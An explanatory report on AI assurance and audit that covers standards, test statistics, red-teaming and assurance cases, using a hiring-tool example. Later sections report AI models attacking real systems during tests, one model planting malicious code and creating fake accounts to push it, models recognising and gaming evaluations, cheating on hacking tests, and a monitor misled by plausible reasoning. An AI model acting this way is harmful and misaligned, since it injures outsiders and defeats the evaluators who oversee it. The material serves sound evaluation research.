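# AI assurance and AI audit: how evidence about AI systems is produced, argued from and checked

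## What assurance and audit mean, and where the words come from

AI assurance and AI audit both respond to the fact that the company that builds an AI system knows more about it than the people who must decide whether to rely on it. A bank that buys a credit-scoring model, for example, rarely sees the data used to build it or the tests it failed. Assurance means producing, evaluating and communicating evidence so that people such as the bank's managers can have justified confidence in a system or the organisation behind it. An audit is a narrower exercise in which an assessor, usually independent, compares a system or organisation with stated criteria and reports a conclusion.

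This gap affects governments too. The UK's AI Security Institute, a state body that tests the most advanced models before their release, has no legal power to make companies share those models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes the institute as dependent on the companies' goodwill. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) reports that commercial assessors also name lack of access to information as a barrier to their work. The firms they assess may withhold information to protect commercial secrets, or because nobody has told them what an assessor needs.

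The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a British government body, described two problems that organisations face in *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021). The information problem is to find out reliably whether a system deserves trust. The communication problem is to get the evidence for this to other people in a form they can use.

### An example: ranking job applications

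Suppose a software company trains a tool on past hiring decisions to rank job applications. A retailer buys the tool for its own vacancies, and its recruiters read the ranked list from the top, so they may never read the applications near the bottom.

CDEI's *User needs for AI assurance* (2021) sorts the people who need assurance by role, and the roles fit this case closely. The developer wants to know that it has built the tool lawfully and responsibly, and to be able to show this to customers. The retailer's head of personnel has to decide whether to buy the tool, and will ask whether it works on the retailer's own vacancies and what happens if it turns out to discriminate. Recruiters need to know enough to use the ranking with confidence and to answer applicants' questions about it. A regulator wants to confirm that the tool complies with the law. Applicants need to understand the tool's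 part in the decision well enough to exercise their rights, although they have no contract with the developer and probably do not know its name.

A single document is unlikely to serve all of these people, because a rejected applicant would learn almost nothing from a table of error rates that helps an engineer.

Developers and buyers can also disagree about who is responsible. CDEI describes developers who say they only make a tool and the buyer must use it correctly, and buyers who say they only use a tool and the developer must make it work. Both may be responsible in practice, and in 2021 regulators had not yet issued guidance to settle this. Anyone who offers evidence about the ranking tool therefore has to say whose conduct it concerns.

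### Claims, evidence and criteria

The most exact vocabulary comes from a joint ISO, IEC and IEEE standard, *Systems and software engineering* (2025), which engineers usually cite by its number, 15026. It defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim has been or will be achieved. A claim is a true-or-false statement that sets limits on a clearly defined property and specifies how uncertain those limits are, how long the statement applies and under what conditions. "The tool is fair" would not qualify, because nobody could show it to be true or false.

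A claim of this kind about the ranking tool might be that, over the next twelve months, for applications in English to the retailer's shop-floor jobs, the tool will place women and men in the top fifth of the list at rates no more than three percentage points apart, with 95% confidence. The property is the difference between the two rates, and its limit is three percentage points. The rest of the claim specifies the period, the conditions and the uncertainty. If the retailer starts using the tool to rank applicants for management jobs, neither the claim nor the evidence gathered for it covers that use.

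Evidence is an observation, record, test result or proof that bears on a claim. ISO/IEC/IEEE list tests, inspections, simulations and audits among the sources of evidence. A spreadsheet of last year's rankings becomes evidence once somebody explains which claim it supports and why. An assurance case is a structured argument that explains how evidence supports a claim, together with the evidence itself. It is called a safety case if its main claim is that a system is safe enough.

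Confidence is justified when it rests on evidence and reasoning that others can inspect. This requirement separates assurance from persuasion, which can produce confidence without any grounds for it. CDEI make the same point by distinguishing trust from trustworthiness. Applicants are harmed if the retailer trusts an untrustworthy tool, but the retailer also loses out if it distrusts a tool that works well.

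Evidence can be useful even when it doesn't change anyone's best estimate. Suppose a small test of the ranking tool finds a gap between women and men of two points, give or take four. A larger test also finds two points, but give or take half a point. Only the larger test gives the retailer good reason to believe that the gap is under three points. ISO/IEC/IEEE defend spending on this sort of work on the grounds that less uncertainty makes for a better decision.

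They also separate two things a buyer might want confidence in: that the finished system meets its specification, and that the specification meets real needs. A hiring tool specified to favour applicants who resemble past recruits may do so perfectly and still be wrong for a retailer whose past recruitment was biased.

Audit has its own vocabulary, which starts from criteria instead of claims. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), the fourth and current edition of ISO 19011, describes an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process of obtaining evidence and judging how far it shows that the criteria are fulfilled. Criteria are the requirements against which the auditor compares the evidence, and they may come from a law, a contract, an industry standard or the organisation's own policies. The retailer's contract, for example, might require the developer to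 compare results for women and men before releasing each new version. An auditor would then ask for the test records and report a finding of nonconformity for any version without one. After considering all the findings, the auditor reaches a conclusion.

### Who checks, and what they check

ISO classifies audits by the auditor's relationship to the organisation being audited. In a first-party audit, the organisation examines itself, as when the developer reviews its own testing. In a second-party audit, someone with an interest in the organisation, such as a customer, examines it, as when the retailer sends its staff to review the developer's testing. In a third-party audit, an independent body, such as a certification firm or regulator, examines the organisation.

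The category depends on whom the auditor acts for. A consultant whom the developer hires to run its internal audit is still doing first-party work, and one whom the retailer sends to audit the developer is doing second-party work, even if neither has met the people under review. An outside auditor's name on the report is therefore weak evidence of independence.

ISO's definition of an audit includes the word "independent", but the standard still allows for internal auditors. It says they should be independent of the function they examine wherever practicable, and acknowledges that this may not be practicable in a small organisation. Independence is therefore a matter of degree. CDEI argue that in many cases first- and second-party assurance will not be enough, because the companies that make, sell and use AI have a business interest in the result. That seems right for the developer. The retailer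 has more mixed interests, because it wants a tool that works but, once it has paid for one, also has a reason to hope for a favourable result.

Checks also differ in what they examine. ISO/IEC/IEEE defines a system as an arrangement of parts that together show a behaviour the parts do not show alone, and counts the people and procedures needed to operate it as part of a complete system. By that definition, the system in the example includes the recruiters and their habit of reading from the top, as well as the software. A test of the software alone would miss what happens when a tired recruiter stops after twenty names.

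An organisation is a person or group with its own responsibilities and objectives. In the title of ISO 19011, "management system" refers to an organisation's policies and objectives and the processes by which it pursues them, rather than to an AI system, as a newcomer might assume. An auditor of the developer's management system could establish that staff test every version for bias, as company policy requires. The auditor could do this without examining the AI system itself, so the audit might not show whether the version now running at the retailer is biased.

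### Accounting, safety engineering and the study of discrimination

The word "assurance" came to AI policy from accounting. A company's managers prepare its financial statements, and investors who cannot inspect the books themselves rely on an accountant to do so. CDEI's *The need for effective AI assurance* (2021) recounts that audit was originally used to validate these statements, particularly by checking them for fraud or error. Tax and data-protection authorities later adopted the idea.

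Accountants describe an assurance engagement as a relationship between three parties. The responsible party answers for the thing under examination, the practitioner examines it, and the intended user relies on the result. These roles differ from the numbering of first, second and third parties, which ranks auditors by their distance from the organisation. CDEI list four further elements of an assurance engagement: subject matter that people can measure or evaluate consistently, suitable criteria to measure it against, enough evidence of good enough quality for the practitioner, and a conclusion that the practitioner states.

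In the example, the developer is the responsible party, an audit firm could be the practitioner, and the retailer is the user, but the fit is imperfect. When a regulator asks the retailer how it chooses staff, the retailer also becomes a responsible party. The applicants, who have the most to lose, may never see the report. Accountants have settled rules for what a financial statement must contain, but the UK government acknowledged in 2025 that technical standards for AI were still being developed, which left it unclear what standards AI systems and their assessors should meet.

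Safety engineering contributed the idea that whoever runs something dangerous must argue that it is safe. In 1988 an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people, and British law has since required offshore operators to submit a safety case for each installation. Regulators of nuclear plants and railways make similar demands. The operator has to explain in writing why this particular plant or vehicle is safe enough, and a regulator then looks for weaknesses in the reasoning. In accounting, by contrast, readers look mainly to the outside auditor's conclusion.

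The 15026 standard belongs to this engineering line, and writers on military AI have borrowed from it. In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, written largely from within the US Department of Defense, Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) define assurance as "grounds for sufficient confidence" that an AI system will achieve its intended outcomes without introducing unacceptable risks. This confidence must hold throughout the system's life, while it operates within its defined scope. They specify unacceptable risks because no system is free of risk. They also warn that much of the safety literature does not address risks that cause no direct physical harm. The ranking tool poses such a risk because its failures deprive people of jobs, and engineers trained to look for fires and collisions have no ready-made list of these failures.

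The term "audit" also comes from social science. Researchers who study discrimination send employers pairs of equally qualified CVs, one under a white British-sounding name and the other under a South Asian-sounding one, and observe how the employers respond. CDEI call the AI version a bias audit, in which the tester submits inputs to a system and observes the outputs. Someone could test the ranking tool this way without access to company records. In 2021 CDEI were already complaining that people used "audit" both for this and for compliance checks, which differ considerably in practice. The disagreement about where assurance stops and audit begins comes partly from the word's two origins.

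### How the vocabulary entered AI policy

CDEI began its programme on AI assurance in 2020. In April 2021 it explained to the public that a shopper's trust in the safety of a ready meal depends on standards and checks all the way back to the farm. CDEI wanted something similar for AI, and gave the example of an employer who recruits with an off-the-shelf tool. It published the full roadmap in December 2021.

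*A Survey on Artificial Intelligence Assurance* (Batarseh, Freeman and Huang, 2021) used the word more ambitiously. It defined AI assurance as a process, applied at every stage of engineering, that ensures a system's outcomes are valid, trustworthy, unbiased and fair. It added that conventional software engineers had rarely used the term, although the first edition of the joint standard on systems and software assurance had appeared two years earlier. Under this definition, assurance means achieving good results. ISO/IEC/IEEE accept that some communities use the word for achieving a claim, some for showing it, and some for both. For an outsider who has to decide whether to rely on a system, showing matters more, because without evidence the retailer can't tell a fair tool from an unfair one.

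British policy has settled on a definition that emphasises showing. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) calls assurance the process of "measuring, evaluating and communicating" something about a system, a process, a product or an organisation. To measure is to gather data on how the system works, for instance how often the ranking tool places women in the top fifth. To evaluate is to assess the risks and implications of those data, often by comparing them with an agreed benchmark. The guidance puts great weight on the benchmark: "without standards we have advice, not assurance." To communicate is to present the results, perhaps in a report or a dashboard, and in time perhaps a certificate.

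Under the formula, a company can measure, evaluate and communicate "something" about its product without committing to a claim that could turn out false. The engineering standard's definition does not have this weakness. Combining the two definitions makes assurance the production, evaluation and communication of evidence that gives justified confidence in a stated claim.

By 2025 the UK government had counted more than 524 companies in the British market for AI assurance, and it wanted to turn the work into a profession. It suggested starting professional certification with auditing, because auditing was relatively mature, and treated auditing as one specialism within the wider field. *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (techUK, 2026) reports that a consortium chaired by BCS, the British professional body for computing, took up the task in June 2026. Its members are drafting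 a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, and mapping what information assessors need to see.

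## How evidence about an AI system is generated, and what each kind can show

The evidence an assessor should ask for depends on the claim and on the system's stage of development. The *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques*, a catalogue kept by Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), sorts techniques by stage. An impact assessment can begin while a system is still an idea. A bias audit can't begin until developers have a version that can process applications, and evaluating the system's actual effects requires people to be using it.

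None of these techniques is conclusive by itself. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) points out that test evidence always comes from one particular test article, under particular conditions, at the points sampled and with the measures used. Anyone who uses it to support a claim about the system in service has to argue that each of these matches real use.

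### Performance and bias tests

A performance test needs a set of inputs, a right answer for each and a rule for scoring. For the ranking tool, the developer might take 300 applications from last year and have two experienced recruiters list the qualifications that each applicant mentions. A tester then runs the tool and counts the applications in which it misses a listed qualification. The resulting error rate supports a claim about that version of the tool on applications of that sort. Its accuracy depends on the recruiters' lists. If both recruiters overlook a forklift licence, the test won't count it as an error when the tool overlooks it too.

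A bias test compares outputs between groups. One method, borrowed from discrimination research, uses pairs of CVs that differ only in the name. This isolates the effect of the name but misses the effect of anything else associated with being a woman, such as a career break. The other method compares the shares of real women and men who reach the top fifth of the list, which auditors often express as a ratio. This picks up the effect of career breaks, but the tester needs many applicants and must know each one's sex. Measuring a gap to within four percentage points takes roughly 770 women and 770 men, and measuring it to within half a point takes about 49,000 of each, more than many employers will see in a year.

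A larger sample reduces only the error due to chance. As Batarseh and colleagues point out, biases that arise in the data do not depend on sample size. If last year's applications all came from one city, adding more of them will not reveal how the tool treats applicants from elsewhere.

### What a test without failures establishes

Even if the tool overlooks nothing in all 300 applications, its failure rate may be above zero. If it fails on a share p of applications, the chance that n independent tests find no failures is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%, since a tool with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every test. Solving for p gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n). The natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, so the bound is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

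For 300 clean applications, the bound is just under 1%. If the retailer receives 20,000 applications a year, almost 200 could still be misread without exceeding that bound. A bound of one in 10,000 needs about 30,000 clean tests. Kaur (2026) calculates the exact number as 29,956 in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*.

| Clean tests, no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance that a tool failing once in 1,000 would pass |
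|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 97% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 74% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | practically nil |

The bound is easy to misread as an estimate. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating whole AI systems, gives the formula with the reminder that "a bound is not a measurement". A tool that never fails would produce 300 clean results, but a tool that fails on one application in 200 would also produce them more than a fifth of the time. A single failure among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%, so a tester who dismisses it as a fluke changes the result considerably.

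The formula assumes that the tests are independent. A developer short of material might write 30 applications and produce ten versions of each by changing names and dates. If the tool reads one version correctly, it will probably read the other nine correctly. Kaur gives the standard correction, which divides the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each cluster and ρ is the correlation within it. With clusters of ten and a modest correlation of 0.1, the 300 applications count as about 158 independent tests, and the bound loosens to roughly 1.9%. Kaur treats this as a rough guide and prefers to model the correlation directly. Repeated attempts at one task raise the same problem, and *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) found that one of OpenAI's published results relied on them.

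The formula also assumes that the tests come from real use. Kaur shows that a clean result on one population of inputs sets no upper limit on the failure rate in another, unless somebody can argue that the two are alike. All the failures could lie among inputs that the test never sampled. Developers often begin with whatever test cases they have, and *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) warns that these often do not follow the distribution of real use. For example, testing a system on typed CVs gives little evidence of how well it will work for a retailer whose applicants send photographs taken on their phones.

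The third assumption is that somebody notices every failure. If the checkers catch only half of the tool's errors, finding no errors in 300 results puts an upper bound of 1% on the rate of errors they would catch, and so 2% on the tool's actual error rate.

Most systems can also fail in several ways. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) sets a separate limit for each kind of critical error in software that reads invoices and similar documents, a task close to reading CVs. Having 95% confidence in all the limits at once requires a stricter test of each. With ten kinds of error and a limit of 1% for each, dividing the 5% risk equally among them raises the requirement from about 300 error-free cases for each kind to about 530.

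Readers of published results often cannot do this arithmetic. *Limits of Statistical Assurance* notes that a reported failure rate of 0%, without the number of trials or a rounding rule, does not establish that there were no failures. It could mean no failures in 20 trials, for which the upper bound is 14%, or 40 failures in 10,000 trials, rounded down from 0.4%.

### Red-teaming and formal verification

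Ordinary tests sample typical inputs, whereas a red team looks for inputs that make the system fail. Its members act as attackers or careless users. They need skill, time, some access to the system and a definition of success. To test the ranking tool, they might copy the job advertisement into a CV in white text, which a recruiter wouldn't see, and check whether the application rises to the top. If it does, and others can repeat the result, the team has proved that the weakness exists, but not how often it will matter, because it chose unusual inputs.

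A red team that finds nothing is harder to interpret. Kaur asks how often the same team, working in the same way, would succeed against an unsafe system and against an acceptable one. In an invented example, it would succeed 90% of the time against the first and 10% against the second. Finding nothing is then nine times more likely if the system is acceptable than if it is unsafe, which is strong evidence that it is acceptable. If the figures are 90% and 85%, finding nothing is only one and a half times more likely. A red team's success rate against unsafe systems therefore means little without its success rate against acceptable ones.

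The developer can estimate the first figure by planting a known weakness in a copy of the system and seeing whether the red team finds it. According to Kaur, AI laboratories routinely build suitable models but almost never report how often their red teams succeed against those models. Kaur also warns against counting every attempt as a separate trial, because a hundred variations tried by one expert, each guided by the one before, amount to a single trial.

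Formal verification relies on mathematical proof rather than on samples, as the other methods do. Engineers describe the system exactly and state a requirement in mathematical terms, then obtain either a proof that the system meets the requirement or a case in which it does not. For the ranking tool, they might prove that changing the name on an application never changes its score. The proof would cover every possible application, while testing could cover only some of them.

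A mathematical proof about an AI system covers only the requirement that the engineers wrote down. It might show that an applicant's name has no effect on their ranking, even though the name of a girls' school lowers them by ten places. Nobody has a mathematical definition of a good shop assistant, so engineers can't prove that the system selects good ones, which is what the retailer cares about most. The proof also applies only to the system as described, which doesn't include a recruiter re-sorting the list by hand.

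### Impact assessments, monitoring and records

An impact assessment is a document that sets out a system's foreseeable harms and the precautions planned against them, based on the intended use, the people whom the system will affect and the relevant law. It supports the claim that the organisation thought about these harms before launch, but cannot show that they did not happen. DSIT lists a separate technique for that, impact evaluation, which is done after people have begun using the system to measure the effects it has had. An impact assessment usually fails by leaving something out. For example, someone who assesses a tool for ranking job applications from its product manual, and never watches a recruiter at work, is unlikely to foresee that recruiters will not read applications ranked below the twentieth.

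Monitoring records what happens in real use, including the rankings, the times recruiters overrule them, and complaints. It can therefore support claims about the current version and the current applicants, and it can turn up things nobody thought to test. On 28 July 2026, for example, the security team at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was alerted by network traffic, rather than by a score, to unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a routine test of hacking ability, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. The models under test had been acting against real people and organisations.

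Monitoring cannot protect whoever suffers the first failure, and it can record only what someone can observe. The retailer will learn how the people it hired performed, but not how the rejected applicants would have performed. Automated monitors can also miss problems in the data they check. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), AISI's study of the July incident, discusses a similar case at the AI company Anthropic. The company's monitor would probably not have raised the alarm, because the model's written reasoning, though invalid, made its actions look justified.

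Assessors use records and interviews to learn what they cannot learn from the finished system. They read change logs, test reports and descriptions of the training data, and ask staff how they worked. This gives an account of how the developer built the system, which can support a claim such as "the developer compared results for women and men before every release". It may also be the only way to learn whether the test applications were used for training. If they were, a good score shows little more than that the system memorised them.

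Staff may describe the procedure in the handbook when they actually follow another one. Records can also be incomplete, or a search can miss some of them. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its models' work and in July 2026 disclosed three cases in which the models had broken into outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth case. Staff found that set in August while collecting files for METR, an independent evaluator. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. A closer reading of the original 141,000 transcripts would not have revealed the fourth case, because it was not among them.

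### Why a correct score can still be weak evidence

A tester can score every answer and do the arithmetic correctly and still measure the wrong thing. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and found widespread gaps in construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the property it is meant to measure. For example, a test that scores the ranking tool by its agreement with last year's recruiters measures how well the tool copies them, including their prejudices.

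Systems can also reach the right answer in the wrong way. UK AISI announced in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its tests of hacking ability. It also reports that the measured ability of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, changes with the amount of computing power the tester allows. A finding that a model cannot do something therefore applies only to that model with the amount of computing power used in the test.

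A test may measure the right property in the wrong setting. Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real messages from chatbot users. By two measures of similarity, the test requests resembled one another at least three times as closely as they resembled the real messages. The tests may still resemble real attacks, since attackers may write more like the testers than like ordinary users. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

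Buyers face the same difficulty with suppliers' figures. *What is AI assurance in practice?* (2025), a report by the accountants' institute ICAEW on a conference it held, quotes Lukasz Szpruch of the Alan Turing Institute on the test results that OpenAI publishes with its models. Szpruch called them generic but a useful first step, and said that users have to test a system in their own environment, for their exact purpose. The retailer should therefore give more weight to a smaller test on its own shop-floor vacancies than to the developer's error rate on office jobs.

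Even a well-chosen test applies only to the version tested. Richard and colleagues observe that an agent that remembers past work is not quite the same system a week later, even if nobody has announced a change. The supplier of an online service may also replace the whole model. In 2026 Google retired its Gemini 3.5 Flash model and redirected requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. If the ranking tool relied on the older model, its test results would now describe a system no longer in use, although nothing at the retailer would look different.

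### Humanity's First Exam

An average score can also hide whether a system gets the same easy thing right every time, which is what a user needs most. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark written at Google to measure this. It has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that change details but keep the same logic.

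An original question entered the benchmark only if at least one of five leading models got it wrong at least once in four tries, and at least three out of four people, working without tools, got it right. Kelly and colleagues then put every question to 18 models six times each. From the answers they calculated the usual score, which is the chance that a single answer is right, and the chance that 16 answers, four to each question in a family, are all right.

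The five best models scored 96% to 98% on single tries. On the stricter measure, which required every answer to be right, they averaged 86% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. Small differences between models also became much larger on this measure. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on the stricter measure.

Some drop is inevitable. If each answer independently had a 97% chance of being right, all 16 would be right only 61% of the time. The best models did much better than that because their errors cluster on particular questions. Across the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and the rest from questions that it got right only some of the time. A tester who asks once will find an error that a model always makes, but an occasional error may not show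 up until the system is in use.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that a model had already got wrong, so the 86% doesn't estimate how reliable these models are in everyday work. It also doesn't show that people are more reliable. The human volunteers got 91% of the original questions right, below the best models' score on a single try, and each person answered a question only once, so their consistency is unknown.

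The marking is another weakness. An AI model graded the answers, and a different model reviewed only those marked wrong, judging about 3% of them defensible. The review could not detect wrong answers marked right, which make a system look safer than it is.

The method would also work well for the ranking tool. Each applicant is ranked only once, and could fairly complain if a second run, or the same CV in a different layout, would have placed them thirty places higher. A tester could submit each application several times in several layouts and report how often its position changes.

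### Models that recognise a test

All test evidence rests on the assumption that the system behaves the same way in the test as in use. A language model may detect from its surroundings that it is being tested and behave differently. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark that measures how well models detect tests, notes that this can bias the results in either direction. A model may behave well because it is being watched, or badly because it concludes that nothing in a simulation has real consequences.

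AISI's investigation of its July incident, published in October 2026, found that in the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into the software of a real developer unconnected to the test, and created fake accounts to press for the code to be accepted. Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated hacking exercises and counted how often eight models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, the newer Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, and Claude Opus 5.5 in none.

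Mythos 5 mentioned that its conduct might be under test in only 2% of the runs in which the investigators examined its reasoning, while the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore say that they cannot confidently attribute the fall to better-behaved models. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), a news report, says that Anthropic and AISI disagree on this point.

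Opus 5.5 had no failures in 300 runs. The formula for failure-free tests would put its failure rate below 1%, but the runs were three repeats of each of 100 scenarios, so they are not fully independent. More importantly, the formula accounts only for chance in sampling, so no number of further runs would help if the model behaves well because it has recognised that it is being tested.

The same exercises may have made another model look worse than it is. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, but in 89% of runs it described its tool results as fabricated in its reasoning. It might not have tried to deliver the code if it had treated the targets as real.

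Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence, even when the model says that the situation is simulated. In the July incident, Mythos 5 had said this about a situation that involved a real person. When the investigators reran the incident in simulation, they added to the model's notes up to 16 clarifications that the developer was a real person with no part in the exercise. When asked directly, Mythos 5 then usually acknowledged that an attack would harm a real person, but with all 16 clarifications it still continued attacking in every run. A model's answers about what it would do are therefore poor evidence of its behaviour.

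Under this advice, a clean test result counts for less than before, while a failure counts for nearly as much. UK AISI had already been cautious about clean results in April 2026, when it tested whether models would sabotage safety research. It said that good results did not establish that the models would never do so, because it had tried only a limited number of scenarios and could not rule out that the models knew they were being tested.

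Studies disagree about how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, so it is unclear how much less a clean result should count. *SayDo* (2026), which tests models that control robots, found that one open model acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous tasks where it seemed to suspect a test and 39% of those where it did not. In one case where it seemed to suspect a test, the model wrote that the right answer might be to refuse but that the testers probably wanted the liquid poured, and then poured it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one experiment in which adding or removing remarks about being tested had at most small effects on open models' answers, and others that found clear effects. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, suggests that this disagreement arises partly because researchers use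 one name for several things. It argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which one was measured.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. The same paper describes an experiment in which researchers adjusted a model's internal workings so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users, though this requires access that outsiders may not have. A simpler precaution is to make test cases indistinguishable from real ones. For the ranking tool, that would mean mixing test applications with genuine ones and keeping the recruiters' lists of right answers away from the developer.

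### Evidence about the product and evidence about the process

Tests, red-teaming and proofs produce evidence about the product, while records and interviews mostly produce evidence about the process that made it. Assessors often separate the two. At the ICAEW conference, Tim McGarr of the British Standards Institution said the institution divides its work into testing products and certifying organisations. For AI, certification mainly means checking a company against ISO 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages its use of AI.

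Product evidence is the more direct of the two. If the retailer wants to know whether the current version of the tool puts too few women in the top fifth, the best way to find out is to run that version and count the women it puts there. The developer's certificate does not settle the question, because the certified procedure may specify too small a test.

But a test result doesn't cover the version the developer will release next month. The retailer cannot check another 300 applications after every update, so it has to rely on the developer to do so, and only evidence about the process can show whether that reliance is reasonable. Some harms are also too rare for tests to rule out. Kaur argues that below a certain rate, developers should stop building larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence.

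Each kind of evidence also helps in interpreting the other. The developer may have tried twenty versions of the tool on the same 300 applications and reported the one that made no mistakes. The formula would then give a bound that the test did not justify, and a reader could discover this from the test log but not from the final result. Likewise, a log that records a bias check before every release is much less reassuring if an outsider runs the tool and finds a gap of ten points. An assurance case has to use both kinds of evidence to assess the same claim.

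Process also determines how long product evidence stays valid. Richard and colleagues argue that for systems that change in service, some evidence can come only from use, so approval becomes ongoing. Where nobody can produce the evidence, they want conditions under which existing results expire and a named owner for the remaining uncertainty. The retailer could write into its contract that the developer's test results expire with every new version and whenever the retailer starts using the tool for a new kind of job. Its head of personnel would then have to decide whether recruiters can keep using the ranking until new results arrive.

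## How an assurance case connects evidence to a claim

The retailer's head of personnel has a test log in which the ranking tool missed no qualification in 300 applications, and wants to know whether the tool will read next year's applications equally well. The log doesn't settle this, because the tested applications are a year old and the developer may have changed the tool since. An assurance case sets out the reasoning from the log to a conclusion about next year, so that others can look for faults in it.

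The top claim is the statement readers must accept or reject. Sub-claims are narrower statements that together establish it, and evidence supports the lowest of them. At each step, an argument gives the reasons why a claim follows from the sub-claims or evidence below it. The context sets the conditions under which the claims apply, such as the employer and the kind of job. An assumption is a claim that the writers accept without evidence and label as an assumption. Richard and colleagues worry most about the argument, because claims and evidence without a sound argument between them look like assurance even though nobody has examined the inference.

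Engineers usually draw an assurance case as a tree with the main claim at the top. The Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) notation has a different kind of box for each of its three elements. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a claim is a "goal", an argument step is a "strategy" and an item of evidence is a "solution". GSN also has separate boxes for context, assumptions and justifications. *Combining Software Evidence*, by Weaver, Despotou and colleagues, says a drawing shows developers what evidence they still need and helps reviewers judge whether the set of evidence is complete.

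An assurance case diagram can look complete and still lack a step in the reasoning. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) points to a published CAE template in which the claim that an AI system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" rests directly on evidence, with no argument between them.

### A small case for the ranking tool

Suppose the top claim is that, over the next twelve months, the tool will misread fewer than 1 in 100 of the applications this retailer receives for shop-floor jobs. Misreading an application means missing a qualification that the applicant lists. Four sub-claims support the top claim.

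| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The test applications resemble the ones the retailer receives | A comparison of the 300 with a random sample of this year's applications |
| The checkers would have noticed a misreading | A trial in which someone plants errors in the tool's output and counts how many the recruiters catch |
| The retailer runs the version that the developer tested | Matching version numbers, and a contract that forbids unannounced changes |
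| The test result is strong enough to put the rate below 1 in 100 | The 300 clean results, and the developer's record with earlier versions |

According to the argument, the retailer can draw conclusions about next year from a clean test only if all four conditions hold. Someone still has to defend the view that these four are enough, meaning that no other difference between the test and real use matters. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, computer scientists who work on critical software, call such a statement a side-claim. They give side-claims their own place in the diagram because much of the remaining doubt about a case tends to be about them.

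*Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) also separates what somebody measured from what the measurement is supposed to tell the reader. Its example is the American bombers that returned from missions in the Second World War with 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines. Planes with badly damaged engines had not come back to be counted, so the statistician Abraham Wald advised armouring the engines rather than the fuselage. The retailer's measurement is that the recruiters found no missed qualification in 300 applications, and the first three sub-claims are needed to turn this into a statement about next year.

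The case has little margin for error. By the formula for failure-free tests, 300 clean results give a 95% upper bound of 0.99%. If the recruiters miss one in twenty of the errors planted in the trial, the bound rises to 1.05% and the test no longer supports the top claim. The developer would then need 314 clean results to support it.

### One defeater

A recruiter points out that some applicants photograph a paper CV with their phone, while all the test applications were typed. This is a defeater for the first sub-claim, because the test gives no information about photographed CVs, though the tool may read them correctly. Philosophers call this kind of objection undercutting. A rebutting objection would be direct evidence that the claim is false, such as applications the tool had misread. Bloomfield and Rushby allow for both kinds in *Assurance 2.0* (2020), the manifesto for their method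 of building cases.

Under their rules, the sub-claim and everything above it count as unsupported until somebody deals with the defeater. The retailer checks its records and finds that 4% of applications are photographs. If the tool misread all of them, it would reach four times the limit, so the objection stands. The developer could test the tool on photographs, but the retailer instead sends them straight to a recruiter and narrows the top claim to the applications the tool reads.

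This answers most of the objection. The software that picks out photographs misses about one in a hundred of them, so roughly 1 in 2,500 applications is a photograph that still reaches the tool. Even if the tool misread every one, they would add only 0.04 percentage points. Bloomfield and Rushby allow a case to keep residual doubts of this sort, which they sort into four grades:

- A significant doubt exceeds the acceptable limit by itself, so the developer has to remove or reduce it.
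- A minor doubt is below the limit, but many of them together might exceed it.
- A manageable class of minor doubts is one whose number and combined severity stay below the limit.
- A negligible doubt stays below the limit even when there are many like it.

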